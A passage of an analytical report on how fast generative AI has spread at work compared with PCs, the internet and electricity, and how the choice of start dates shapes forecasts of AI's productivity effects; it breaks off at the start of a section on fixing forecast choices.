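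The October revision changed the figures but still concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The *Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* article in *Management Science* has the same headline figures but concludes that AI has spread faster. All versions used the same start dates. The newer conclusion fits the revised data better, since 33 percent adoption for AI after two years is clearly ahead of 25 percent for the PC after three, whereas the earlier AI estimate of 26.5 percent was close enough to call a tie. A tie also became harder to defend after later survey waves, which found that 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI by the second quarter of 2026, a level that computers took more than a decade to reach.

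### Counting from the first usable product

Esposito and Zhang used the same survey data but measured from an earlier point, which they call the first usable product. This is the Niagara transmission line of 1896 for electricity, the three machines of 1977 for computers, the commercial opening in 1995 for the internet, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in February 2019, for AI. They treat the IBM PC and ChatGPT as a later stage, the mass standard, which came about four years after the first usable product in both cases.

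On their dates, computers had reached 25 percent of workers after seven years, 37 percent after 12 and 46 percent after 16. The internet had reached 16 percent after two or three years, 26 percent after five and 42 percent after six. Generative AI had reached 45 percent about seven years after GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's spread at work has been "fast but not without precedent", with the internet as the precedent.

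The next table applies both sets of dates to the same data, interpolating linearly between survey years. It also includes GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to developers in 2020. The first AI survey already found more than 25 percent of workers using AI, so the first column gives only an upper limit for AI.

| Start event | Years to 25 percent of workers | Years to 42 percent of workers |
|---|---|---|
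| ChatGPT, 2022 | under 2 | 3 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | under 5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | under 6 | 7 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 3 | 10 |
| First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 7 | 14 |
| Commercial internet, 1995 | 5 | 6 |

AI reached 42 percent sooner than computers did for every pair of start dates, but the size of its lead varies widely with the dates chosen. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents newer results from Bick and colleagues, reports that AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. Counting AI from ChatGPT and computers from the IBM PC gives roughly the same ratio. Counting from GPT-2 and the machines of 1977 makes AI twice as fast. AI is 1.4 times as fast with GPT-2 and the IBM PC, and almost five times as fast with ChatGPT and the machines of 1977.

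The comparison with the internet depends much more on the start date than the comparison with computers does. AI took half as long as the internet to spread if we count from the release of ChatGPT, about as long if we count from GPT-3, and a year longer if we count from GPT-2.

GPT-2 is a weak match for the computers of 1977. A customer could buy an Apple II in a shop, write programs on it at home and, from 1979, run a spreadsheet. GPT-2 continued whatever text someone typed, and tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. OpenAI at first released only a small version, which users had to download and run themselves. In 2019 the makers of the programming tool TabNine built a version on GPT-2 that suggested the next piece of code, so it may have crossed the viability threshold for those programmers. For drafting a letter or summarising a report, it was worse than doing the work by hand.

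The 1977 computers weren't much use in an office either, as Esposito and Zhang could reply, but people bought enough of them to make them a business. GPT-3 was the first OpenAI language model with paying customers. If "usable" means that somebody will pay for it, AI's start date is 2020, and its spread at work looks almost the same as the internet's.

The internet's start date of 1995 also comes later in its development than GPT-2 does in AI's. Universities had been using the network for years before 1995, and the cross-country studies date its invention to 1983. Counted from 1983, the internet took 18 years to reach 42 percent of American workers. Bick and colleagues pair the internet's commercial opening in 1995 with ChatGPT, which is a closer match. The precedent that Esposito and Zhang found therefore comes largely from comparing an early version of AI with a mature version of the internet.

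Another weakness of the internet figures is that they jump from 26 percent of workers in 2000 to 42 percent in 2001 and are still at 42 percent in 2003. A change in the survey seems at least as likely an explanation as a real surge in use followed by a plateau. If the survey did change, the internet may have passed some of these levels earlier or later than the table suggests.

### Growth between two surveys

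Comparing how fast use grew between surveys avoids the argument about start dates. Computer use at work rose by 2.4 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1989 and by slightly less from 1989 to 1993. Internet use rose by 6.5 points a year from 1997 to 2001. Generative AI use rose by 6.8 points a year from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. This was nearly three times the rate for computers at similar levels of use and about the same as the rate for the internet.

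The newest survey wave makes this less certain. Harvard University puts workplace use at 40.5 percent in August 2026, almost five points below the previous quarter. Each wave in 2024 had about 3,500 employed respondents, and with samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than two or three points. Summer doesn't obviously explain the drop, because use rose between the second and third quarters of 2025. Overall use, including at home, fell only from 61.8 percent (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*) to 60.8 percent.

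One low reading is weak evidence that workers are giving up AI, and the series also dipped in late 2024. But if the August figure is right, AI use at work has grown by 3.6 percentage points a year since August 2024. That is still faster than computer use grew, but much slower than internet use did.

Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* describes a separate survey of 23,717 employees, which found a higher rate of AI use, 50 percent in February 2026. Its data also go further back, to mid-2023, when 21 percent of employees used AI less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Some of them may have been using older kinds of AI before ChatGPT existed. If so, counting from November 2022 makes the spread look faster than it was.

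### Users and hours

Workers can answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" whether they asked ChatGPT for one short email last month or use it all day. Bick and colleagues therefore also asked how often people used it and for how long. In their February 2025 revision, 26.5 percent of workers used AI, 22.9 percent had used it in the past week and 9 percent had used it every workday. On days when they used it, about a third of users spent an hour or more with it and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes.

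The Census Bureau never asked in its computer surveys how much time people spent using computers, so nobody can make the same comparison for PCs. The surveys counted a secretary who worked at a word processor all day in 1984 and a manager who looked at a screen once a week equally as computer users. If early computer users spent more of the day at their machines than AI users do now, computers were further ahead in 1984 than the 25 percent suggests.

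To estimate the share of work hours, Bick and colleagues combined the answers on days and minutes. Suppose someone worked 40 hours over five days, used AI on more than one day but not every day, and spent between 15 minutes and an hour with it each time. The least this could mean is two days of 15 minutes:

lowest share = (2 × 0.25 hours) / 40 hours = about 1.3 percent

The maximum is one hour on each of four days, or 10 percent of the work week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the range for November 2024 was 1.3 to 5.4 percent. The range is so wide because the answer categories are broad.

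*Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) puts the range for 2025 at 2.0 to 8.1 percent. It also finds that occupations differ far more in the share of workers who use AI than in how much each user relies on it. In computer and mathematical jobs, 63 percent of workers used AI, compared with 19 percent in personal services. Those who used AI did so for 17 percent of their work hours in the first group and 13 percent in the second.

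The table collects recent figures for several measures.

| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 62 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |
| American firms that use AI | 24 percent | October 2026 |
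| Employees who use AI daily | 13 percent | February 2026 |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 6 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours saved | 2 percent | Second quarter of 2026 |

The figures for weekly use and work hours come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which also reports that the share of work hours was 4.1 percent in late 2024. The share was 5.3 percent in the August 2026 survey, down from 6.3 percent.

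AI had passed a 10 percent adoption threshold by the first survey if we count workers, but it still hasn't reached that threshold if we count work hours. The gap is much larger at 50 percent. If both measures followed logistic curves through their 2024 and mid-2026 readings, half of workers would use AI by early 2027, but AI would take up half of work hours only around 2036. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the lags would be about four and 14 years. The curves have nearly the same growth rates (r is 0.29 and 0.26), so almost all of the difference comes from how low the share of hours is today. The 2036 date isn't a serious forecast, because many jobs may never involve that much AI use, and fitting the curves to the August 2026 readings instead moves the two dates to 2029 and 2048.

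Hours of use are also a better match for the electricity data than counts of users. Esposito and Zhang compare the eight years that motors took to supply a tenth of factory power with the 24 percent of firms that used AI less than eight years after GPT-2. But horsepower measures how much of the work motors could do, whereas a firm counts as an AI user if it uses AI for anything. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours, which was 6 percent about seven years after GPT-2. By that measure, AI is spreading about as fast as factory motors did, or slightly more slowly. This is only a rough check, because an hour with a chatbot is hard to compare with a horsepower of motor capacity, but it makes AI look much less exceptional than the count of users does.

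### What counts as a firm that uses AI

The wording of a survey question can change which firms count as AI users. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau's regular business survey asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions" instead (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used ChatGPT to write advertisements might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

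Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2023 and 10 percent in October 2025. A month later, under the new wording, the share was 17 percent. Adoption had been growing by 3.9 points a year, so the change in wording added nearly two years' worth of growth. A plot that doesn't mark the break will show a sudden surge in late 2025. Under the new question, the share rose to 24 percent by October 2026. Adoption did speed up, then, by about seven points in 11 months, although some of that may be because the broader question captures more kinds of growth.

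The question's wording also changes the measured lag. Under the old question, firms reached the 10 percent threshold almost three years after ChatGPT's release. If the broader question would have raised every figure by 70 percent, the September 2024 figure would have been nearly 10 percent instead of 5.7 percent, and firms would have crossed the threshold about a year earlier.

Even 24 percent is far below the share of workers who use AI. The Census figure gives small firms the same weight as large ones, and it misses many people who use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it. Bick and colleagues quote the head of a software company who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when employees frustrated with their firms' systems signed up for his company's online storage on their own.

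Surveys of managers give much higher estimates of AI adoption than surveys that count every firm equally. In November 2025, 17 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and about 41 percent of workers used generative AI. A survey of senior leaders that month estimated that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and 54 percent at firms that had adopted large language models. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), which compares these surveys, attributes most of the difference to whom they sample and what they count. It adds that managers and workers know different things about their firms, and that some respondents may report AI use because it sounds good.

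These figures are consistent with one another. If one department of a bank uses a fraud-detection model, the bank's whole staff counts toward the 78 percent, even if few of them have ever used AI. But a forecaster with a 50 percent threshold could argue either that AI had finished spreading by November 2025 or that it had barely begun, depending on which figure they used.

### Why people in the same job differ

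*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, reports a more detailed survey. Workers gave their occupation, saw its ten most important tasks, and said which they did and which AI helped with. An Equitable Growth article of the same title, on the same research, puts the sample at nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. The August 2026 version of the paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

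People who do very similar work differ widely in their use of AI. In the threshold model, people adopt a technology once it is worthwhile for them. If that depended only on AI's abilities, nearly everyone who does a given task would start using it at about the same time. Predictions of which jobs AI can help with explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the prediction. Clerical workers use AI less than those predictions imply, and people with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more.

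Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may face privacy rules or have weaker technical skills. The threshold model can account for privacy rules, because AI isn't yet viable for a clerk whose employer forbids it. Weaker skills fit the learning explanation better, because training or practice could improve them without any change in the technology. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare workers who do the same task under the same rules. The survey's finding about similar tasks doesn't provide that comparison.

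AI companies' conversation records can show how much people use a product, but, like people's memories, they are a poor guide to which occupations have adopted it. In one dataset, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written material, though only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. Most people who edit with AI are doing it as part of something else, such as a legal brief or a research report. The company sees the text but usually not the user's job.

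### Time saved and productivity

Bick and colleagues also asked how many more hours users would have needed last week to do the same work without AI. In November 2024 the answers came to 5.4 percent of users' work hours, or 1.4 percent of all workers' hours. Because AI users earn more than average, the saving was worth 1.9 percent of all labour when weighted by wages. Labour accounts for about 57 percent of production costs in their calculation, which gives:

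potential gain in output = 1.9 percent × 0.57 = about 1.1 percent

Workers' reported time savings imply a 33 percent gain in productivity for each hour spent with AI, not far above the average of 27 percent in several experiments. The agreement is encouraging, but workers are guessing how much time they saved, and the calculation assumes that they use all of that time to produce more. Bick and colleagues warn that the gains might not appear in productivity statistics because workers may spend some of the saved time on breaks.

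By their later estimates, time savings rose from 1.6 percent of work hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If output responded as in the calculation above, that increase would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, close to Sichel's 0.26 points for computers in the years of Solow's paradox. The 1995 acceleration in productivity growth was more than four times as large.

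An addition of 0.3 points is consistent with the small aggregate effect that Carollo and colleagues found in mid-2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting gains are likely. Tech Newsday mentions another survey, in which more than 80 percent of companies using AI had not yet seen productivity gains from it.

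Dating the end of AI's lag by when productivity growth rose, as Edquist and Henrekson did for steam, would be misleading because the pickup came before most firms had used AI for anything. If the lag ends only when AI itself noticeably raises national productivity growth, its end has not yet been observed. If AI began to raise growth in 2026 and economists took as long to notice as they did with computers, they might not agree that it had done so until near the end of the decade.

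## Forecasts about AI that argue from past lags

AI's lag has no end date yet, so forecasters have to reason from other technologies or from how AI itself works. The three forecasts described here measure different things. The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes AI rapidly improving itself. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way but is very unlikely to bring double-digit economic growth in the next 10 to 15 years.

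| Forecast | Start event | Viability threshold | End event | Impact measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | New methods such as language models, with no fixed year | Differs by task, and is higher where errors are costly | Transformation of the economy and society | Who uses AI, for how long and for what |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | None stated; they take AI's abilities as given | Growth of 10 percent or more by about 2041 | Growth in national output |
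| AI Futures Project | AI that speeds up AI research, expected between 2027 and 2035 | Good enough for AI companies, politicians and armies | Extreme AI capabilities | What those users can do with AI |

### Slow effects, stage by stage

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They call this the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. Their argument has four steps:

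1. AI has its effects when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Before a new capability has large effects, companies must build products, users must learn to work with them, and organisations and laws must change.
3. Each of these stages has its own speed limit, and many of the limits lie outside the AI system.
4. Better AI therefore can't remove those limits by itself, and the effects will be slow even if AI's abilities improve quickly.

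*AI as Normal Technology* calls a new method an invention, a product that uses it an innovation, and the decision to use the product adoption. In an example from Narayanan's slides of the same title, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. People who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and extreme personalisation is the later adaptation.

In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan cites the discovery of the principles of electromagnetism as an example of electricity's invention stage. Electricity then took 50 years to get from Faraday's experiment to Edison's power stations, while language models took five to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. If those are the right events to compare, AI has already gone through one stage ten times as fast, and a forecast that it will take decades to spread has to be based on the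 later stages. If AI was instead invented in the research of the 1950s, this stage took longer than electricity's.

The next table adds four past lags to three possible start dates for AI. Each lag ends with a rise in American productivity growth.

| Past lag | From AlexNet, 2012 | From GPT-3, 2020 | From ChatGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial computers, 44 years | 2056 | 2064 | 2066 |
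| First power stations, 38 years | 2050 | 2058 | 2060 |
| First mass-market PCs, 18 years | 2030 | 2038 | 2040 |
| IBM PC, 14 years | 2026 | 2034 | 2036 |

If "decades" means at least 20 years from the essay's publication, the conclusion holds with the two longer lags and fails with the two shorter ones, whichever of the three start dates is used. Moving AI's start date changes the result by ten years, while choosing a different past lag changes it by 30. Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit to any of these lags, so their case depends on whether the speed limits are real.

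Part of their evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they describe about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They conclude that AI's diffusion in such work lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons.

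But one of their own examples points to a different explanation. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It hadn't crossed the viability threshold, so a hospital that didn't use it wasn't late to adopt it. The lag is decades long if it is counted from when researchers devised the method behind the tool, but it may not have begun if it is counted from when that method beats older statistical methods at predicting sepsis.

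Their case for counting hours is stronger. They cite an early survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most used it infrequently, it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, which they convert into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Bick and colleagues now put the share of hours for late 2024 at 1 to 7 percent. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.25 to 1.75 points, and the top of that range is no longer small.

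The AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. This is a good objection if the question is AI's influence, but it is weaker for productivity, because a tool that people use for a small part of their work usually saves only a small part of the work's total cost.

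### Why double-digit growth is unlikely

Moll and Imas's expectation of "long and variable lags" adapts Milton Friedman's remark about monetary policy and isn't an estimate from past technologies. They suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent.

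They add that any delay makes the later growth rates more extreme. An economy that grows by an average of 10 percent a year for 15 years ends up 4.2 times as large. If it grows by only 2 percent a year for the first five years, it needs to grow by 14 percent a year for the next ten to reach the same size.

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows such rates, because machines that replace workers remove labour as a bottleneck. But they argue that in practice five conditions would all have to hold. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. Firms would need buyers and a reason to invest. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI would have to automate research.

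Only the need for fast automation is directly about a diffusion lag. The condition on spending could limit growth even without a lag. If AI did half of an economy's work for free, and people wanted the products of both halves in fixed proportions, all the workers could move to the other half and double its output. The economy would double in size and then stop growing. Over 15 years, that is 4.7 percent growth a year. For growth to average 10 percent over the same period, AI would have to take over about 76 percent of the work. Fixed proportions are a harsh assumption, since people would probably buy more of whatever became cheaper, but even a much milder version would slow growth.

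Different start dates barely affect this forecast, because it depends more on the size of past accelerations than on their timing. American labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in the mid-1990s, and growth in manufacturing output per hour rose by 3.6 points after the First World War. If AI added the larger increase to the whole economy's current growth of about 2 percent, the total would still be below 6 percent. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent already assumes a bigger boost than computers gave.

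AI might exceed the past accelerations, however, because no earlier technology could do research on its own. Baily, Byrne and colleagues classify generative AI both as a general-purpose technology and as an invention that makes inventing more efficient, like the compound microscope. They find this encouraging for the level of productivity, but point out that growth also depends on how quickly the economy reaches that level. A 20 percent productivity gain adds 1.8 percentage points a year to growth if it takes ten years, and less than half a point if it takes 40.

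The list of five conditions can also make rapid growth look less likely than it is, because the conditions aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 60 percent chance, all five would hold only 8 percent of the time. But if AI did automate research, fast automation of everything else would become much more likely, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects.

Moll and Imas say they are not making a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous, but they have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet and still see growth above 10 percent before 2041.

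The opposite view has prominent supporters. International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that Jack Clark said AI could raise American output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 10 percent a year, or less after inflation if the figures are in current dollars. The gain would come within eight years of ChatGPT's release and be several times as large as computing's, which came 14 years after the IBM PC. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

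### Fast effects through the boldest users

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong users. Its argument can also be put in four steps:

1. The boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious ones.
2. The users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.
3. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models, so AI will speed up AI research in a loop that begins within 2 to 10 years.
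4. The far more capable AI that results will help to overcome obstacles elsewhere.

This argument depends on when the self-improvement loop begins, for which the group gives a range eight years wide. It doesn't use a historical lag, so dating AI from GPT-2 or ChatGPT makes no difference. The accompanying remark that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever is less secure, because AI's lead over the internet in workplace adoption disappears if the count starts with GPT-2.

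Some of the group's adoption figures are doubtful. It cites a study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. On a logistic curve, that is an r of almost 2.8, nearly ten times the rate for American workers, so the samples for the two years probably differed. The group also cites a finding that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. "Clinical decisions" is the broader category, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

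The guide's general answer is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. But the guide adds that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This is better evidence for fast diffusion than for slow diffusion, because a software update removed an obstacle that had lasted almost a year.

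Which users matter depends on the event used to mark the end of the lag. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption, so the date of the first serious misuse of AI depends on the boldest user. National productivity is an average over everyone, which is why computer makers' very fast productivity gains in the late 1990s added less than one percentage point a year to national growth.

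Another argument for speed does depend on start dates. An article from the IMF (2025) compares computing with the early impact of steam, finds computing's productivity gains unprecedented in speed and size, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. Measuring steam's lag from high-pressure engines instead of Newcomen's or Watt's would weaken the claim about speed but wouldn't affect the claim about size.

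### Obstacles that don't depend on dates

Regulation can slow the adoption of AI regardless of the year from which the lag is measured. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and to the European Union's AI Act. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors and lawyers use chatbots on their own, often against company policy. Both can be right, since a rule that keeps a diagnostic device out of a hospital doesn't stop a doctor from typing a treatment plan into a chatbot, so the lag will be short for private use and long for approved devices.

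The need to reorganise is a weaker reason to expect a lag of decades. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves. That fits David's account of factories. But factories near hydroelectric plants reorganised within about ten years, and the firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied got most of their gains from computers within five to seven years. A delay of decades therefore needs some further cause, such as expensive buildings that owners don't want to replace.

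The argument for slow diffusion is strongest for physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely test them on a large scale. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI could learn much faster if it got more out of each hour of experience. That is a fair point about learning, but it doesn't address building the cars, and the group accepts that factories and robots pose greater barriers than office work.

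However, companies can deliver AI over networks and devices that people already have, whereas electricity needed power lines and a motor in each factory. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant delivery has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", though they think it feels dramatically faster because everyone must now decide at once whether to use each new feature. "Slightly" seems too weak for office tasks, where new equipment was a large part of the cost of earlier technologies, but it may be right for a hospital, where the software was never the main obstacle.

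### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, AI can help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, explaining itself to new users and drafting the documents that a regulator requires. The AI Futures Project considers AI so general, and in some ways so similar to a human, that fitting it into existing work is almost trivial, since a lawyer could consult it much as they would a paralegal. If so, AI's lag should be shorter than those of earlier technologies when measured from any comparable start date.

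How much shorter depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up:

new lag = old lag × (share AI can't speed up + share it can / how many times faster)

Suppose a firm needs ten years to adopt a technology fully: four for software and design, three for retraining, and three for construction and permits. If AI does the software and design ten times as fast, the lag falls to 6.4 years. If AI did them instantly, the lag would be six years. Combining the tenfold speedup with halved retraining time would reduce the lag to 4.9 years.

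Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't overcome outside bottlenecks by improving its own technical design. This doesn't fully answer the AI Futures Project, which also expects AI to act on the bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Even then, some delays would remain. A clinical trial must last long enough for a drug's effects and side effects to appear, unless regulators accept other evidence.

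So far there is little sign that AI is speeding up its own adoption. OpenAI still sends engineers to customers such as John Deere to help them use its models. If AI were making adoption easier, its share of work hours should grow at an increasing rate, but the share fell in the latest survey. One low reading doesn't rule out a later acceleration. If the growth rate r for work hours doubled from 0.26, AI's share would reach half around 2031 instead of around 2036.

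Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. The 2025 guide barely discusses self-improvement, though they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. In July 2026, Narayanan stood by the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs, and added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had made measuring progress toward self-improvement one of their research priorities (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The three researchers still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now ask how institutions could remove bottlenecks, for instance by testing drugs faster. If institutions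 succeed, the lag could shorten without any further advance in AI.

### Three or four past technologies

The historical argument rests on three cases, steam, electricity and computing, or four if the internet counts separately. Economists chose these technologies after they had succeeded, and they may have little in common with AI. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb emphasise that general-purpose technologies differ in what they make cheap. Electricity made it cheap to put power where a machine needed it. In their account, AI makes prediction cheap, where prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. Old shafts and buildings slowed factories' switch to electricity, but a firm that uses AI predictions may mainly have to change who makes its decisions, and nobody knows whether that takes more or less time.

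The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, and that this doesn't follow. Both sides would expect a slow start, so it can't show which of them is right.

In the policy part of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe because there is no useful set of similar past events. A critic could reject forecasts of AI's effect on growth for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people have adopted new technologies many times, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened. This reply works for adoption, which has dozens of past cases, but much less well for national productivity, which has three.

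Even if AI belongs with these technologies, three lags are weak evidence. If all four lags come from the same process, AI's is equally likely to be the shortest, the longest or either of the two in between. With n past cases:

chance that the next lag falls outside the known range = 2 / (n + 1)

If past lags and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next lag falls outside the range of n past lags is 2/(n + 1). That chance is 50 percent with three past cases and 12.5 percent with the 15 technologies in Comin and Hobijn's cross-country study. However, the lags in that study end when a technology arrives in a country, not when it raises productivity.

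People who forecast from past lags usually argue that a rough base rate is better than none, and the alternatives, including expert surveys, are indeed poor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116, 69 years later. In a survey one year earlier, the gap was 104 years. The two questions differ in more than deployment, and question wording can move answers by 10 to 15 years, but a gap that shrinks by 35 years in one year is not a stable guide to how long deployment will take.

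To be better, the base rate would have to predict lags for technologies that forecasters hadn't used to calculate it. The only real test so far has been to apply electricity's 38-year lag to computing. That lag puts the productivity surge six years too early if the count starts with the first commercial computers, 14 years too late if it starts with the microprocessor and 24 years too late if it starts with the IBM PC. The base rate would also have to predict better than a simple extension of AI's own adoption curve, and give similar answers for every reasonable start date. The table of past lags fails that last requirement because its results range from 2026 to 2066.

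Past technologies are a better guide to the size of AI's effect, because none of the three raised national growth to anywhere near 10 percent. But if the same reasoning applies to size, there is a one in four chance that AI will boost growth more than any of the three did, and three cases can't be used to estimate how much more.

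## Rules for dating and reporting lags in AI forecasts

A forecaster who adds a past lag to a start date for AI is using this formula:

forecast date = AI's start date + (past end date − past start date)

Computing's lag from the IBM PC in 1981 to faster American productivity growth in 1995 is 14 years. Added to ChatGPT's release in 2022, it gives 2036. Starting both counts from an earlier kind of event moves AI's start date back but also lengthens the past lag, so the two changes tend to cancel. When a forecaster moves from an earlier pair of events to a later pair, the result is:

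change in forecast = years between AI's two events − years between the past technology's two events

If both technologies took equally long to get from one event to the other, the forecast doesn't change at all.

The table adds computing's lag, measured from four start events, to three start dates for AI.

| Computing's start event | Lag to 1995 | From AlexNet, 2012 | From GPT-2, 2019 | From ChatGPT, 2022 |
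|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, 1947 | 48 | 2060 | 2067 | 2070 |
| Microprocessor, 1971 | 24 | 2036 | 2043 | 2046 |
| Mass-market PCs, 1977 | 18 | 2030 | 2037 | 2040 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 14 | 2026 | 2033 | 2036 |

Esposito and Zhang match the microprocessor with AlexNet as breakthroughs, the computers of 1977 with GPT-2 as first usable products, and the IBM PC with ChatGPT as mass standards. Counting each computing lag from the matching AI event gives forecasts of 2036, 2037 and 2036. Pairing events from different stages gives forecasts as early as 2026, if the IBM PC's lag is counted from AlexNet, and as late as 2070, if the transistor's lag is counted from ChatGPT.

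The three forecasts from the matched dates agree because of the events chosen, so their agreement doesn't confirm any of them. In whole calendar years, computing took six years to go from breakthrough to usable product and four more to reach a mass standard, while AI took seven and three. Because the spacing is so similar, any end date for computing, even a wrong one, would have produced three forecasts within a year of each other.

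Other pairings give different dates. Matching the transistor with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gives 2004, when no AI productivity surge occurred. Matching 1993, when 46 percent of workers used a computer, with 2026, when 45 percent used generative AI, gives 2028. That is eight years earlier than the ChatGPT pairing gives, because computers took 12 years after the IBM PC to reach that level of use, while AI took about four after ChatGPT.

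For electricity, a 40-year lag from the first power stations ends around 1921. Matching Edison's New York station of 1882 to AlexNet puts the equivalent date for AI at 2051, and matching the Niagara line of 1896 to GPT-2 puts it at 2044. The second date is seven years earlier because the two electricity events were 14 years apart and the two AI events were seven years apart. Esposito and Zhang name no mass standard for electricity, so a third AI date can't be calculated.

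These dates illustrate the method and aren't predictions. Stage matching narrows the range for each past technology, but it can't show whether AI will behave more like computing or like electricity.

Nine rules would make such forecasts easier to compare. Some have precedents, and the rest are proposals.

### Name the decision

A forecaster should first say what decision the forecast is for, because that determines the end event. Suppose a finance ministry is projecting tax revenue for 2040, and a union is negotiating a contract for office workers that runs to 2029. The ministry needs to know when AI will raise national productivity, while the union needs to know when employers will start to gain from it. Research on computers found gains inside large firms 6 to 10 years after the IBM PC, compared with 14 years in the national figures. Counting the same lags from ChatGPT's release in 2022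 would put gains inside large firms at 2028 to 2032 and national gains at 2036. A union that relied on the national forecast could therefore wrongly assume that employers won't gain from AI before its contract ends.

This proposal makes each forecast less useful to everybody else. Someone writing for the general public may have to publish several.

### Fix the choices before doing the sum

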